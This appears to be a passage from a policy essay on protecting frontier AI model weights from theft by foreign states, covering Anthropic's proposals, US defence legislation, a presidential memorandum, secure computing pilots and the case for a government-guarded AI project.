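Anthropic proposed no specific standard for security against states. Its proposal names "sophisticated state actors" as a threat but asks only for security "scaled to the consequences of compromise", which a company and a regulator could interpret differently. The proposal lists failures for which an agency could seek civil penalties, including not conducting required evaluations, not publishing a safety framework and not reporting incidents. It does not list poor security, although a company could face consequences for lying about its security.

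Anthropic's proposals for outside evaluators are more demanding than the accord's. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, and could publish their concerns as long as they kept secrets such as a model's design. Anthropic worries about "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to the most important cases, and that a common fund could pay them. The same arrangement would suit security inspections, although inspectors who saw a company's defences in detail would become targets for spies.

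In October *Politico* published a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, as Anthropic had suggested in June that they should. The government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. That would do little against theft, because a thief may already have the weights by then. The reported terms include no standard for security against attacks by states.

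The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In June Anthropic had said Congress should do so only if it also passed a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Anthropic replied that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

| Measure | Legal force | What it requires on theft | Attackers the company must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
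| White House Accord | None | Nothing specific | Not specified |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding | Disclosure of security practices | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but helps show compliance with a binding law | A stated security goal and defences to match | Insiders and non-state outsiders, and states if the company should expect them |
| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | A security programme, regular testing and reports of any theft | Not specified, though it mentions states |

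### Help that only a government can give

The US measure that deals most directly with theft by states places no duty on developers. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. The agency must identify the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most. It may work with companies only if they volunteer.

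The idea has support from both parties. According to FedScoop, two Republicans and two Democrats backed the House version of a related bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, and one senator from each party backed the Senate version. As introduced, the bill would also have required the NSA to describe how the government might build advanced AI in its own highly secure environment. Section 6601 has no such requirement.

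President Trump offered companies more practical help in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. He gave the military and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies. The help could include:

- intelligence about likely attackers
- assistance with vetting staff
- joint attempts to break into AI systems
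- better physical protection for data centres
- security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone"

Companies can't easily buy any of this elsewhere. An intelligence agency may know that a job applicant has met a foreign spy, while a company's own background check would probably find only an ordinary employment history. The NSA can also warn a developer about a hacking group before the group reaches its network.

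Rosen and Covino want the NSA to extend its existing partnerships to frontier developers and to the data centres that hold their weights. The agency's team for this work, now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, has the stated purpose of protecting national security systems and defence contractors, so it might not prioritise a commercial model that no agency uses.

Voluntary help is limited because a company can decline it without breaking any rule. The 2015 act that protects companies from liability when they share details of cyber threats is also unreliable. It has repeatedly lapsed, and Congress has renewed it only temporarily, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to say less when the government most needs to know about an attack.

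Companies may also fear what the government will want in return. In the same memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change it without approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. CFR, a US think tank, thinks the government is trying to gain leverage over frontier AI companies because it can't build frontier AI itself.

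Accepting NSA officers into its buildings would be awkward for Anthropic, which is in court with the Pentagon. But the memorandum allows exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence, so the government could still warn a company about spies during a dispute over contracts.

A separate executive order, signed on 2 June, encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days to review powerful models before release, as Government Executive (2026) reports. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the order also sets up classified tests of models' hacking ability but does not require licensing. The tests could show which models a foreign state would most want to steal. But a pre-release review may miss a research model that its developer never plans to sell. Rosen and Covino want the government to negotiate access to those internal models too.

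### Testing a secure site and dividing the cost

Rosen and Covino want the government to work with industry to test a small pilot site that would run only finished models. The pilot would show what such a site costs, but reveal little about how hundreds of researchers could keep changing a model under the same restrictions. A company might also use the pilot as a reason to delay stronger security until the results are in.

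Much larger spending would have to follow the pilot. Developers have the stronger duty to pay for defences against criminals, because they profit from the models and any company has to guard its property. If those costs raise the price of AI, customers will be helping to pay for protection against a danger that their demand helps to create.

Defence against a foreign intelligence service is more like national defence. Everyone in the country benefits, including people who never use the product, and research on tamper-proof chips would help every developer. If that research were left to the companies, most would wait for a rival to do it. This is a good case for public funding, but a direct subsidy would reward companies that had neglected security, and some of them are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

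The government could instead pay as a customer. Trump's memorandum called for a plan for high-security AI computing sites, if Congress provides the money. Rosen and Covino want the Department of Energy to buy computing power for safety and security research in secure environments. A company would have to meet a high security standard to win the contract, and the revenue would help it recover the cost.

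But buying secure capacity protects only the copies of a model kept at the secure site. If the developer also keeps the weights in an ordinary data centre to serve the public, a thief will target those copies instead. A contract would fully protect a model only if it set the same security standard for every copy.

Some of the cheapest improvements would be within government. Rosen and Covino recommend at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the small federal centre that tests frontier models. That is about 1 per cent of the roughly $8 billion a year that SL5 might cost a company the size of Anthropic. With more experts, CAISI could judge a company's security better, but it would need a law to make the company act on its advice.

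### A government-guarded project

Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies can ever do enough. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if that were its top priority. The expert estimated that getting the probability below 10 per cent would more or less require a government project. This is one person's judgement from 2024, though RAND was similarly doubtful that year.

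Unlike a company, the US government can investigate staff intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking, and station soldiers at a data centre. It also has the NSA, whose staff break into foreign networks and know how other states would try to break into American ones. Aschenbrenner imagined something like a joint venture, with the companies working for the government much as aircraft makers do. He did not expect civil servants to train the models.

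Combining the leading projects would also give a state fewer chances to steal a model. In the earlier example, a state had a 41 per cent chance of stealing at least one model from five well-defended companies. Against a single project with equally good defences, the chance would be 10 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because the state could concentrate all its spies on that project. A single traitor could also give away all of the combined project's work.

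Governments also protect secrets less reliably than this argument assumes. Aschenbrenner admits that their record is imperfect, and his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. The Manhattan Project had army guards, censored mail and isolated laboratories, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

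The most serious worry is what the government would do with a monopoly. Anthropic owned Claude, so it could refuse to let the military use the model for mass surveillance. If the government controlled the only frontier project, nobody outside the government could refuse. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) already accuses the administration of giving only "lip service" to civil liberties in its plans for military and intelligence AI. Congress and the courts could supervise a secret project, but they would depend on the people running it for information.

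Secrecy would harm science too. When physicists first discussed hiding their work on fission, Niels Bohr objected on principle, insisting that secrecy must never enter physics. In AI, secrecy would also create practical problems. Outside researchers find faults that developers miss, but few of them have security clearances. Foreign scientists, who make up much of the field, might have to leave.

A government could avoid many of these problems by guarding the most dangerous research models without owning them. Companies would keep separate projects and could still refuse some uses. The government would clear their staff, protect their buildings and test their defences, and civilian inspectors could report to Congress on what the models were doing. Several protected projects would be easier to steal from than one, but this arrangement would give the president far less power.

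### What the companies' lobbying reveals

A developer gives up little by asking the government for intelligence or secure buildings, because taxpayers bear much of the cost. Asking for strict rules is better evidence that it fears theft, since the rules would bind the developer too. Anthropic's proposal to report every theft of weights therefore counts in its favour, because no company would want to tell the government that it had lost control of its best model, even in reports exempt from public-records laws.

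Anthropic's silence about security levels is harder to explain. In its own safety policy, Anthropic recommends that every developer of AI able to automate research have security roughly equal to SL4, and says it can't promise to do this alone. A law is the natural solution, yet Anthropic left SL4 out when it told governments what to require of all large developers.

Anthropic may have had good reasons. RAND did not design its levels for certifying companies, and a fixed list of controls could soon be out of date. A law could avoid this by specifying which attackers a company must be able to stop, such as a leading state in its routine operations, and letting an agency update the details. Anthropic may also have thought that Congress would reject such a demand. The administration has tried to avoid regulation, and even its June order was written with "an eye toward not making it regulatory",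 according to the national cyber director, as reported by CyberScoop.

Politics is a weaker excuse for the accord, because the companies could have promised more than the government required. The six that pledged to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour could also have set a date for protecting the weights against state attackers. The same promise would have bound all six, so none would have had to fear losing ground to the others. A shared pledge would have been hard to enforce, and Chinese developers would not have signed it. But it would have burdened the companies less than a law, and it would have tested their claim that competition holds them back.
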